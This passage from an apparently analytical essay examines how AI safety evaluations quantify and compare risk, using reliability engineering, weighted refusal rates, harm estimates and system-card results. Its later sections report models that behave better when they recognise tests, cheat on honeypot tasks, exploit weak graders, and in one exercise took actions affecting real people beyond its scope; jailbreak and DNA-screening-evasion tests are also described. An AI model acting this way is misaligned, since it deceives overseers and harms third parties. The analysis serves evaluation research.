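| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability*, multiply the probability of failure per demand by the demand rate (the number of demands per year) to get the frequency of hazardous events. A system that fails on one in 1,000 demands and faces 10 demands a year fails 0.01 times a year on average, or once a century.

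A year has 8,760 hours, so this is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ failures per hour. That puts the system in the SIL 1 band, although its failures per demand put it in the SIL 2 band. The two columns agree only at about one demand a year, which is also roughly the standard's boundary between them. According to Electropedia, the standards body's online vocabulary, a low-demand system faces at most one demand a year and at most two demands per routine test of the equipment. This system faces 10 demands a year, so it needs the hourly rating.

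The multiplication also assumes that demands and failures are independent. Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* reproduces the standard's warning that the hazard rate is higher when demands and failures share a cause. Attackers break this assumption for language models, because they learn which requests work and send more of them. A model that fails on one test prompt in 1,000 may fail far more often once people share that prompt.

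A developer also cannot look up a model's test failure rate in the first column and claim a SIL. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* points out that the standard's per-demand figure is an average unavailability, the share of time equipment cannot respond. Software can be available and still respond wrongly, so its failure rate per request is a different quantity. The chapter also argues that statistics apply to software safety even if a program always fails on the same inputs, because those inputs may arrive at random.

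### Weighting failures by how common requests are

AI safety tests rarely include either the demand rate or the harm. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues found that 166 of the 210 benchmarks they reviewed (79%) rely mainly or entirely on pass-fail proportions. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those give a principled basis for them, such as earlier research or an industry standard.

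Their first proposal is to weight each failure rate by how common the request is:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence.

The refusal rates in their example come from *AIR-Bench 2024*, a benchmark of 5,694 prompts based on government regulations and company policies. The prevalences come from *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a dataset of about a million conversations collected by offering free access to ChatGPT to people who agreed to share their transcripts. The table shows the published example for Claude 3 Haiku, with the formula recalculated in the last column.

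| Type of request | Refusal rate | Prevalence | Printed result | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.978 | 0.0005 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| Hate and toxicity | 0.951 | 0.0014 | 0.00007 | 0.00007 |
| Violence and extremism | 0.806 | 0.0079 | 0.0115 | 0.0015 |
| Sexual content | 0.848 | 0.0593 | 0.0012 | 0.0090 |

The printed results for violence and sexual content don't follow from the formula. A fuller table in the paper's appendix reverses the two refusal rates, giving 0.848 for violence and 0.806 for sexual content, with results of 0.0012 and 0.0115 respectively. The main table seems to have swapped the refusal rates and the results but not the prevalences. With either set of refusal rates, sexual content is the most frequent failure, although the main table shows violence.

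The example still supports the main point that similar refusal rates can accompany very different exposure. But 1 minus the refusal rate is not quite the rate of harmful answers, because it also counts ambiguous answers, which AIR-Bench gives a middle score. The AIR-Bench paper also acknowledges that refusing everything may not be ideal. Each prevalence is the share of conversation turns that a classifier flagged, and those turns may not resemble AIR-Bench prompts.

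Yu and colleagues write that the weighting preserves the ranking of models. This is true within one category, where every model's failure rate is multiplied by the same number, but a total over several categories can rank the models differently. Claude 3 Opus refuses more often than the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 in three of the four categories, and its average refusal rate is slightly higher (85% against 83%). But Llama 3 refuses sexual requests more often, and these make up 86% of the total prevalence in WildChat, so its weighted failure total is lower.

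Usage data are a weak point, as critics of such estimates would expect. WildChat's users were anonymous, and its creators warn that this may have attracted more toxic conversations. They also give prevalences for two other collections: ShareGPT, which contains conversations that users chose to share, and Open Assistant, whose prompts come from crowdsourcing. Applying all three to the same refusal rates gives these totals:

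| Source of prevalences | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 3 8B | Lower total |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 0.0200 | 0.0137 | Llama 3 |
| ShareGPT | 0.00035 | 0.00028 | Llama 3 |
| Open Assistant | 0.00020 | 0.00026 | Claude 3 Opus |

Yu and colleagues reply that they don't aim for precise estimates, and that even coarse prevalences can change how people interpret a benchmark. That is a fair defence of comparing types of harm within one collection, but a poor one of comparing models by their totals, since here the choice of collection changes the totals up to a hundredfold and reverses the models' order.

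### From a failure rate to a sum of money

The second proposal adds severity. Yu and colleagues estimate what copyright violations by GPT-4 Turbo could cost a platform with 1,000 users who each send 10 queries a day. They call it a Fermi estimate, a rough calculation meant to get the order of magnitude right.

| Factor | Estimate | Running result |
|---|---|---|
| Queries per year | 3.65 million | 3.65 million queries |
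| Share that are jailbreak requests for copyrighted material | 1% | 36,500 requests |
| Share of these on which the model fails | 0.6% | 219 failures |
| Share of failures that lead to a lawsuit or payment | 0.2% | 0.44 cases |
| Damages per case | $31,591 | About $13,800 |

Yu and colleagues round each factor to a power of ten or a half power and get about $10,000 a year.

The failure rate is the only factor that comes from a safety benchmark. It measures how often a fixed set of jailbreak templates succeeds on HarmBench's copyright requests, and real users may write more or less effective jailbreaks.

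The enforcement rate is the number of American copyright lawsuits in one year, 3,944, divided by about two million takedown notices. Those notices mostly concern material on websites, and nobody knows whether rights holders would pursue a chatbot's answers at the same rate. Many infringements also never lead to a notice.

The damages figure has a problem that is easier to fix. It is the geometric mean of 202 court awards (the average of their logarithms, converted back into dollars). Calculating an expected loss requires the ordinary mean, which is higher because a few awards are very large. If the awards follow a lognormal distribution with the spread that the paper reports, the ordinary mean is about $400,000, and the annual estimate rises to nearly $180,000. The original list of awards would give the exact mean.

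The weakest factor is the 1% for jailbreak requests about copyright, because it is the share of jailbreak prompts of any kind in WildChat, where Zhao, Ren and colleagues counted 9,845 uses of seven well-known prompts. About two-thirds of those uses involved prompts with names like "Narotica" and "EroticaChan", which people presumably didn't use to obtain copyrighted text. If one jailbreak in 100 concerned copyright, the estimate would fall from $13,800 to $138. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that no reliable figure exists, and add that 1% could also be too low because people can ask for copyrighted text without a jailbreak.

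The calculation is useful mainly for showing which data are missing. Better safety testing could improve only the 0.6% estimate, and the other factors are uncertain by several orders of magnitude.

### Total harm and harm per use

Yu and colleagues also built a small benchmark of their own, which tests how chatbots respond to American teenagers with mental-health problems. A language model rated each answer on five aspects of a therapist's competence, and matched an expert's rating on 77% of 30 items. The researchers then estimated a monthly burden for each model:

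burden = conversations per month × average of (severity × shortfall in competence).

The number of conversations depends on how many young people ask chatbots for such advice, how often they ask, how many use each company's chatbot, and how common the problem is. The table gives the results for suicide attempts that caused an injury. The last column is calculated from the others by dividing the burden by the implied number of conversations.

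| Model | Teens who use the chatbot | Answers rated below "good" | Such answers per month | Burden | Burden per 1,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-sol | 59% | 12.5% | 46,200 | 15,900 | 43 |
| gemini-3.6-flash | 23% | 9.7% | 14,000 | 7,700 | 53 |
| claude-sonnet-5 | 3% | 12.5% | 2,300 | 1,200 | 65 |

(The paper prints 10% for Gemini's reach, but its 14,000 answers follow from 23%, which is also the figure in the survey it cites.)

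The OpenAI and Anthropic models both give inadequate answers 12.5% of the time, but the OpenAI model's estimated total burden is about 14 times as high because ChatGPT reaches about 20 times as many teenagers as Claude. Per conversation, however, the OpenAI model has the lowest burden of the three models. The equal rates don't show this because they ignore how far each answer falls short. Gemini has the lowest share of inadequate answers. The evaluator was checked on only 30 items, so the differences per conversation may not be real, but small errors wouldn't change the fact that a different model does best on each of the three measures.

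A health agency deciding which company to approach first should look at the total burden, because an improvement to ChatGPT would help far more people than the same improvement to Claude. A parent choosing a chatbot needs the burden per conversation, because a developer can have a low total simply by having few customers. A parent who used the total would pick Claude, but if all of ChatGPT's conversations in this category moved to Claude, the estimated burden would rise from 15,900 to roughly 23,000.

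The usage figures behind the totals are rough. The estimate of 5.4 million users comes from *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Bozick and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 1,058 people aged 12 to 21. By its percentages, about 3.4 million of those users were 18 or older. Excluding them would cut every total by more than half but leave the 14-fold ratio unchanged, because each model's total uses the same number of users.

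Errors in each chatbot's reach do affect the ratio. Faverio and Sidoti (2025), in *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025*, asked teenagers which chatbots they ever use, for any purpose. A teenager who tried Claude once counts as much as one who talks to ChatGPT every night. McBain and colleagues didn't record which chatbot people consulted, so their survey can't be used to correct this.

Neither figure measures how much harm the chatbots added. For that, one has to subtract the harm that would have happened anyway. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) does this for attacks carried out with the help of AI:

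added harm = (N × P × h with AI) − (N × P × h without AI),

where N is the number of attempts, P the chance that one succeeds, and h the harm per success. Suppose that criminals make 100 attempts a year without AI, 5% succeed, and each success costs $1 million. If AI raises the attempts to 150 and the success rate to 6%, the total is $9 million, but AI added only $4 million of it. For teenagers, the alternative to an inadequate answer may be no help at all. McBain and colleagues cite a figure of 40% for adolescents with a major depressive episode who received no mental health care. The added harm could therefore even be negative, which a burden based on shortfalls can never be.

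### Who sets the severity weights?

The mental-health benchmark rates the severity of each scenario using four levels from an existing clinical scale, from no need for action to a need for immediate action. Experts helped convert the levels into weights of 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1. Suppose one model gives five bad answers at the second-lowest level, and another gives one equally bad answer at the highest. With these weights, the first model scores 0.5 and the second scores 1, so the first looks safer. With equally spaced weights (0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1), the first scores 1.67 and looks less safe.

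No test can show which weights are right, because they express how much one kind of harm matters compared with another. Yu and colleagues accept this and recommend taking severity levels from established frameworks, such as the Abbreviated Injury Scale in trauma medicine, and stating whether the steps between levels are equal. They also want affected communities to take part, and they advise against hiding disagreement behind a majority vote, since demographic groups can rate the same answer differently.

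Taking severity levels from an established framework makes them less arbitrary, but the framework may not specify how much worse one level is than the next. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025), which rates the ways benchmarks can mislead, adapts its severity levels from a US Department of Defense standard. Its assessors still have to judge likelihood without a statistical model. Two teams could use the same levels and get different risk scores.

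A developer can make the comparison less dependent on weights by publishing the number of failures at each severity level. Readers can then apply their own weights or check whether one model stochastically dominates the other. If one does, it is safer under any weights that rise with severity.

### Harms that nobody has observed

For catastrophic harms, both the failure rate and the demand rate may be unknown. If a model receives 100,000 independent test requests for help with a mass-casualty weapon and never fails, its failure rate could still be as high as about 0.000046 at 99% confidence. If people make a million comparable requests a year, the expected number of failures could be anywhere from zero to about 46 a year. Multiplying this range by an enormous harm per failure gives a range too wide to rank two models.

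Some researchers fill the gaps with expert judgement. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) breaks an attack into factors such as the damage done and the chance that each step succeeds. Experts first estimate the risk without AI, then how each factor would change if attackers used a model with given benchmark scores. A computer draws many random values from the experts' ranges and combines them into a distribution of total risk. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses this method to express the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks as expected economic damage per year.

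Having experts convert failure rates into dollars of expected harm produces a common unit, but figures from different panels aren't traceable to the same reference. To compare their figures, two developers would need to use the same experts, or at least the same published table linking benchmark scores to risk.

A deeper objection is that AI failures come from interactions between people, organisations and software, so multiplying separate probabilities misses how they happen. Yu and colleagues reply that this is true of all complex engineered systems. Nuclear and aviation engineers also treat their risk models as incomplete, and use them alongside safety margins and other analysis to compare orders of magnitude and find the largest contributors to risk. The reply is persuasive about complexity, but less so about data, because those industries can draw on decades of component failures and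 near misses.

Yu and colleagues also suggest treating a benchmark's failure rate as a lower limit on the risk in use, then adding a safety margin. This is cautious if the test misses many kinds of failure, but it can be wrong if the test contains only jailbreaks, because they may produce failures much more often than ordinary requests do.

IEC 61508 does not allow engineers to claim fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 demands, or one in a billion hours, however favourable their calculations are. A similar minimum for AI would stop developers from claiming a negligible risk of catastrophe by multiplying several optimistic guesses together, though someone would still have to decide where to set it.

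## What would make frontier evaluations from different developers comparable?

A minimum claimable failure rate would be comparable across developers only if they all measured failures the same way. Developers design many of their own tests and publish the results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models.

Two of the latest cards date from November 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two are the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. SecureBio, which tests AI models for biological risks, examined Astra before its release and published *GPT-6.2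 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026).

### Seven results and the pairs they form

The table lists results from the two developers and SecureBio. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the first figure from Anthropic's card, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the second. The third comes from OpenAI and is for the previous model, GPT-6 Astra.

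| Model | Result | Denominator and attempts | Judge | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.2 | Awareness of being tested shaped a choice in 43% | Audit transcripts, one score each | A language model, using readings of internal activity | Mythos's lighter set |
| Mythos 5.2 | 13 of 16 said they could not have done the task in 16 hours without it | Participants in one biology scenario | The participants | Mythos's lighter set |
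| GPT-6 Astra | 91.5% refused | OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests | OpenAI | Refusals trained into the model |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, first variant | 2.1% refused | Requests in a screening-evasion test | SecureBio | Biology classifiers off |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, production variants | 100% refused | Requests in the same test | SecureBio | All on |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, "railfree" variant | Score of 69.8% | The same test | SecureBio | No biology safeguards |
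| GPT-6.2 Astra, first variant | About 61% correct | Virology questions it answered, at least ten runs | Answer key | Biology classifiers off |

The screening-evasion test measures whether an agent can get around the software that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders. The classifiers are separate programs that block dangerous requests or answers, whatever the model itself would have done.

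The refusal rates of 91.5% and 2.1% both describe how often a model refuses without help from classifiers, but they can't be compared because one comes from jailbreaks about hacking and the other from requests about DNA screening. The gap therefore doesn't show that refusals fell sharply between the two models. SecureBio has better evidence of a drop, because earlier pre-release models had refused every request on its test with classifiers off.

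SecureBio reported the 2.1% refusal rate to OpenAI, which supplied an updated variant that refused 100% of the requests with the classifiers still off. Within a few weeks, two variants called "GPT-6.2 Astra" therefore had refusal rates of 2.1% and 100%. Evaluators have to specify the variant and the safeguards as well as the model so that readers can tell what was measured.

The score of 69.8% is comparable with the 72.8% that SecureBio gives for GPT-6 Astra, because both models took the same test with their safeguards removed. Whether the three-point gap is meaningful depends on the uncertainties. Virology scores can also be compared between developers. In SecureBio's chart of the same test, the GPT-6.2 Astra variants are at the top beside Claude Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model. These scores are comparable because one laboratory tested all the models, but they measure what the models know,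 not how safely they behave.

Both developers report on test awareness, but the shared name is misleading. Anthropic's 43% for Mythos 5.2 is the share of transcripts that scored at least 6 out of 10, meaning that readings of the model's internal activity connected the awareness to a concrete choice. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of test awareness than GPT-6 Astra, according to the highlights discussed in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Each developer has evidence of a rise within its own family of models, but these results don't show whether Mythos 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra recognises more tests.

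Results within one developer's documents can also come from different settings. In an August update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it runs safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting in deployment, because most use happens there, and capability tests at the highest. Both choices are sensible, but a low rate of harmful answers at the lowest setting does not show that the model is safe at the highest, where its capability was measured.

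Developers often avoid these problems by comparing a new model with their own previous one. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra produced about half as many flags for serious misalignment as GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic likewise compares the cyber abilities of Mythos 5.1 with those of Mythos 5 and Opus 5. A result relative to GPT-5.6 Sol can be compared with one relative to Opus 5 only if someone has run both of those older models through the same test.

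### A reference that everyone shares

MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, grades chatbots against a common reference in its safety test, AILuminate. In version 1.0, which Ghosh, Frase and colleagues (2025) describe in *AILuminate*, a chatbot answers prompts in 12 hazard categories, which range from violent crime to unqualified medical advice. An evaluator built from language models marks each answer as a violation or not. MLCommons then divides the chatbot's violation rate by that of a reference derived from two open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters each. This ratio determines every grade except the top one, which sets a fixed limit on the violation rate.

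The table gives the limits for version 1.0 and works them out for two invented reference rates.

| Grade | Limit on the violation rate | If the reference rate is 2% | If it is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Below 0.1% | Below 0.1% | Below 0.1% |
| Very Good | Below 0.5 times the reference | 0.1% to 1% | 0.1% to 0.5% |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times | 1% to 3% | 0.5% to 1.5% |
| Fair | 1.5 to 3 times | 3% to 6% | 1.5% to 3% |
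| Poor | Above 3 times | Above 6% | Above 3% |

In the first results, from December 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was rated "Very Good" and GPT-4o "Good", a direct comparison that system cards rarely allow.

If small open models become safer and MLCommons replaces the reference, grades can fall although no graded system has changed. A chatbot with a violation rate of 2% would drop from Good to Fair when the reference rate moves from 2% to 1%. The order of the systems stays the same, because they all share the new denominator, but an old Good and a new Good no longer mean the same thing. Conversion is easy if MLCommons runs both references on the same prompts with the same evaluator:

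ratio to new reference = ratio to old reference × (old reference rate / new reference rate).

If the prompts or the evaluator change at the same time, the tester also has to rerun some of the old systems, for the reasons shown by the VLA-Arena audit.

Dividing by a reference doesn't cancel the evaluator's errors either. Suppose that an evaluator catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers. The reference truly violates the rules in 2% of answers and a new system in 0.5%, a ratio of 0.25. The expected reported rates are

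reference: 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.01 × 0.98 = 0.0278,

new system: 0.9 × 0.005 + 0.01 × 0.995 = 0.0145.

Their ratio is 0.52, so the new system is rated Good when it should be rated Very Good. No system could be rated Excellent with this evaluator, because even a perfect one would have a reported rate of 1%.

Showing that a system meets the fixed limit of 0.1% also takes a lot of data. In a hazard category with 1,000 prompts, a system with no violations has a 95% upper confidence bound of about 0.3% on its violation rate, three times the limit for the grade.

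For frontier models, the bigger gap is in coverage. AILuminate scores answers to single prompts, whereas many of the worrying results in the latest cards concern agents that work for hours. Other outside tests fill part of that gap. Anthropic reports in its June 2026 card that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a benchmark from the company Gray Swan for prompt injection, the technique behind agent hijacking. An outside ranking is more useful to a buyer than a ratio to Anthropic's previous model, but developers decide which outside rankings to put in their cards.

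### One model in several laboratories

When laboratories need to know whether their results agree, metrologists send them samples of the same material and compare what comes back. The spread of results has two parts. Repeatability is the variation when one laboratory repeats the test, with standard deviation s_r. Differences between laboratories add a further standard deviation, s_L. The total, called reproducibility, is

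s_R² = s_r² + s_L².

Suppose three institutes each send the same model 1,000 requests and report unsafe rates of 0.04, 0.07 and 0.10. Sampling alone explains a standard deviation of about 0.008, but the three results have one of 0.03. Solving for s_L gives 0.029, so nearly all of the spread comes from how the institutes ran the test. (An estimate from three laboratories is itself very rough.)

This matters for system cards because each developer is a single laboratory testing its own model. If two developers' methods differ as much as these institutes' do, the uncertainty in the gap between their models' rates is √2 × 0.03 = 0.042, and the rates have to differ by about 0.085 before the gap is strong evidence of a difference between the models. A developer that calculates its uncertainty only from the number of prompts would get about 0.02.

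National AI institutes have begun to run such exercises. The American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B in a 2024 pilot. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes a larger exercise, which Singapore led with participants from Japan, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. They tested two open models in ten languages, with over 6,000 newly translated prompts about privacy, crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Human annotators and a language model judged the answers.

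The strength of the models' safeguards varied by language and type of harm, as did the reliability of the language model used as a judge. The participants attributed some of the problems to translations that ignored local context, insufficiently tested instructions for the judge, and unclear guidelines for annotators. These are faults in the measuring procedure, and a single institute might have reported their effects as properties of the model.

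The design has a weakness as an interlaboratory comparison, though, because different people usually have to judge each language. A gap between Korean and Kiswahili can therefore come from the model, the translation or the annotators. Separating these causes would require two teams who read the same language to label the same answers independently. A companion exercise on AI agents explicitly focused on problems of method and did not try to rank models. Singapore led its work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led its work on cybersecurity.

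Open models suit this work because every institute can run an identical copy. For a closed model, institutes depend on the developer for access, and the SecureBio case shows that the variant can change from one week to the next. In a joint test of Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, each company would have to keep one variant unchanged throughout.

### Guidance on what to report

If developers keep their own tests, they can at least describe them fully enough for readers to see which results are comparable. In January 2026 the US standards agency NIST published a draft guide, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*. It covers choosing a benchmark that fits the evaluator's objective, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results. It recommends quantifying uncertainty, sharing details of the test and limiting claims to what the test supports. The guide is voluntary.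 It covers only automated benchmarks, so it would help with SecureBio's virology questions but not much with Anthropic's biology trial, in which people worked with the model and graders scored their reports.

Outside evaluators have their own standard, AEF-1, from the AI Evaluator Forum. SecureBio aims to follow it and checks the GPT-6.2 Astra assessment against it in its full report. SecureBio also says that it kept control of its methods, although OpenAI suggested ways to draw out the model's full abilities.

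The treatment of refusals shows how much one extra number can do. SecureBio leaves refused questions out of its virology scores. OpenAI has counted refusals as successes in its own biology tests, to get a cautious upper limit on what a model can do. A third option is to count them as failures. If a model refuses a share r of the questions and answers a share s of the rest correctly, the scores are

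refusals left out: s,

refusals as failures: (1 − r)s,

refusals as successes: r + (1 − r)s.

For r = 0.2 and s = 0.6, the same answers can score 60%, 48% or 68%. Anyone who knows r can convert one score into the others exactly. Without r, a reader could mistake a difference in scoring for a difference between models.

The conversion doesn't work for a model that refuses everything. Its score is 0% if refusals count as failures, 100% if they count as successes, and undefined if the tester leaves them out. Someone who wants to know how much help ordinary users can get should count refusals as failures, but someone worried that thieves might steal the model and strip out its safeguards needs the upper limit, which counts refusals as successes.

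Reports also need dates and version numbers. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and revised the alignment section six days later, clarifying, among other things, which tests it had built after training. The change log lists the revision, but a researcher who had copied the original into a table of models would have no record of it.

Full reporting makes it easier to see that two tests differ, but it does not make them the same test. If both November cards had followed NIST's draft exactly, readers would know more about how each developer looks for test awareness but would still have no common scale for measuring it.

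### Models that recognise the test

A shared test with a shared evaluator can still treat two models differently if one of them more often recognises that it is in a test. Let q be the rate at which a model misbehaves when it doesn't recognise the test, a the share of runs in which it does, and d the drop in misbehaviour that recognition causes. The measured rate is then

R = q − a · d.

Suppose two models both misbehave in 10% of the runs they take for real use and never in runs they recognise as tests. If the first recognises 20% of the tests and the second recognises 80%, their measured rates of misbehaviour are 8% and 2%, so the second looks four times as safe. Testing with more prompts does not reduce this bias.

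To correct for it, a tester needs both a and d. Anthropic's 43% is an estimate of something like a. cheema objects that the card offers little or no estimate of d, not even whether awareness makes Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse. A worst-case calculation shows how much this matters. If the model misbehaves in 2% of the audit transcripts where awareness didn't affect any choice, and its behaviour without awareness is unknown in the other 43%, its overall rate without awareness could be anywhere from 1.1% (0.57 × 0.02) to 44% (1.1% + 43%). For Opus 5, with awareness at 32%, the same assumption gives a range of 1.4% to 33%. The upper ends are implausible, but ruling them out requires an estimate of d.

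One way to estimate the effect is to tell the model it is being tested and see what changes. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) did this with a honeypot, a task that offers an easy chance to cheat. It added a line that described the environment as part of a benchmark measuring how agents behave.

| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
|---|---|---|
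| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

Fable 5.2 cheats less in both columns, but the gap between the models is 23 percentage points without the line and 46 with it, so making the test more obvious doubles the apparent improvement. If Fable 5.2 already recognised some of the runs without the line as tests, 34% underestimates how often it would cheat on a task it believed was real.

Other results in the same post suggest the same thing. On a benchmark of honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task that had exploitable flaws but wasn't built as a trap, and peralice's impression is that it exploits weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5 does. peralice spent a few days on this work and calls it very tentative. The added line may also hint at what the testers want, which is different from the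 model recognizing a test unaided.

Two evaluators can agree on how models rank in a test and still not know whether the ranking will hold outside it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking exercise that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran on Mythos 5, with internet access on and cyber safeguards off. In 9 of 43 runs (21%, with a 95% interval of roughly 10% to 36%), the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested. But according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagree about whether newer models did better because of improved training or because they were aware of being tested.

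OpenAI similarly warns in the revised GPT-6 Astra card that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and that readers should weigh it together with the findings on test awareness. Mowshowitz expects future Astra models to be aware of tests all the time unless OpenAI changes course. If he is right, it will be impossible to compare runs in which a model recognises the test with runs in which it does not, because there will be no runs of the second kind. Tests built from records of real work, such as OpenAI's simulation of coding tasks, are probably harder to recognise than invented traps, but they give the model few chances to do something catastrophic.

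### Arguments in place of a common unit

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. Engineers have long written them for nuclear plants and railways. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments for AI into four kinds: the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, outside controls would stop it, it is trustworthy even though it could do harm, or credible AI advisers vouch for it. A refusal rate, a proof and an expert's opinion can all support the same case, each at the step where it is relevant, so they don't need a common unit.

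Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, has this form. Its section on misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, rests on eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, which is an argument from inability. Two later ones concern how likely Anthropic is to stop the harm if a model is misaligned. The third claim, that unknown severe misalignment across most situations is very unlikely, has four supporting claims:

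- Experience with earlier Anthropic models makes it unlikely.
- Experience with training processes designed to be adversarial makes it somewhat unlikely.
- The particular training of these models was somewhat unlikely to produce it.
- The results of the alignment assessment make it unlikely.

These four have no common unit, but probability can connect them. In a hypothetical example, the chance of hidden misalignment, based on experience with earlier models, is 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. An aligned model always passes the alignment assessment, and a misaligned one passes half the time. A pass then halves the odds to 1 to 18, and the chance falls to 5.3%. If the misaligned model recognises most of the tests and passes 90% of the time, the chance falls only to 9.1%. Test awareness therefore weakens a safety case as well as a score. The report lists as a limitation that this awareness may be more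 common than Anthropic believes.

Multiplying the evidence this way also assumes that the four lines fail independently, which they may not. If the alignment tests missed the same fault in earlier models, experience with those models is weaker evidence too, and the first and fourth claims fail together. A reader who can see the structure of the argument can at least find such shared weaknesses, which an average of four scores would hide.

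A drawback of safety cases is that they don't produce a ranking. If Anthropic and OpenAI each argued that a risk was low, their conclusions would be comparable only if both meant the same thing by "low" and had considered the same possible failures. Readers could still compare the arguments step by step, for example by asking which developer relies more on its model's lack of ability. A score wouldn't show this reliance, which matters because an argument from inability no longer holds when the next model is more capable.

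### When part of the evidence is secret

All of this assumes that someone outside the company can trace the conclusion back to the evidence. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is an attempt to do so by METR, an independent evaluator. METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and calls its review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither. METR made small changes after Anthropic commented but did not alter its conclusions.

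Their best guess was that the risk was low, though mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of the safeguards or the alignment training. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the published version made them think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Because of such redactions, readers of the public report could follow every step they were given and still come away with too favourable a view.

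METR also assessed how much AI is speeding up research inside Anthropic. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers move faster. If faster progress is dangerous, publishing the evidence may add to the risk. But withholding it also protects Anthropic's commercial lead, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive contributed. Test designers have a different reason to withhold material. MLCommons keeps AILuminate's official prompts private because developers could otherwise train on them.

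Metrology does not require every link of a calibration chain to be public. A customer who buys a calibrated scale rarely sees the laboratory's records and relies on an accreditation body that has inspected them. METR's second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), moves towards that arrangement. Anthropic gave METR a private version of the report and extensive internal data. Anthropic could redact anything non-public, but METR had the right to disclose whether there were redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, and thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

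Such a statement shows readers where the public evidence is incomplete and how much the conclusion depends on the hidden part. Accreditation bodies go further by inspecting competing laboratories against the same requirements. Hidden evidence could support a comparison between Anthropic and OpenAI only if one reviewer had similar access to both companies and the same right to describe what each had withheld.
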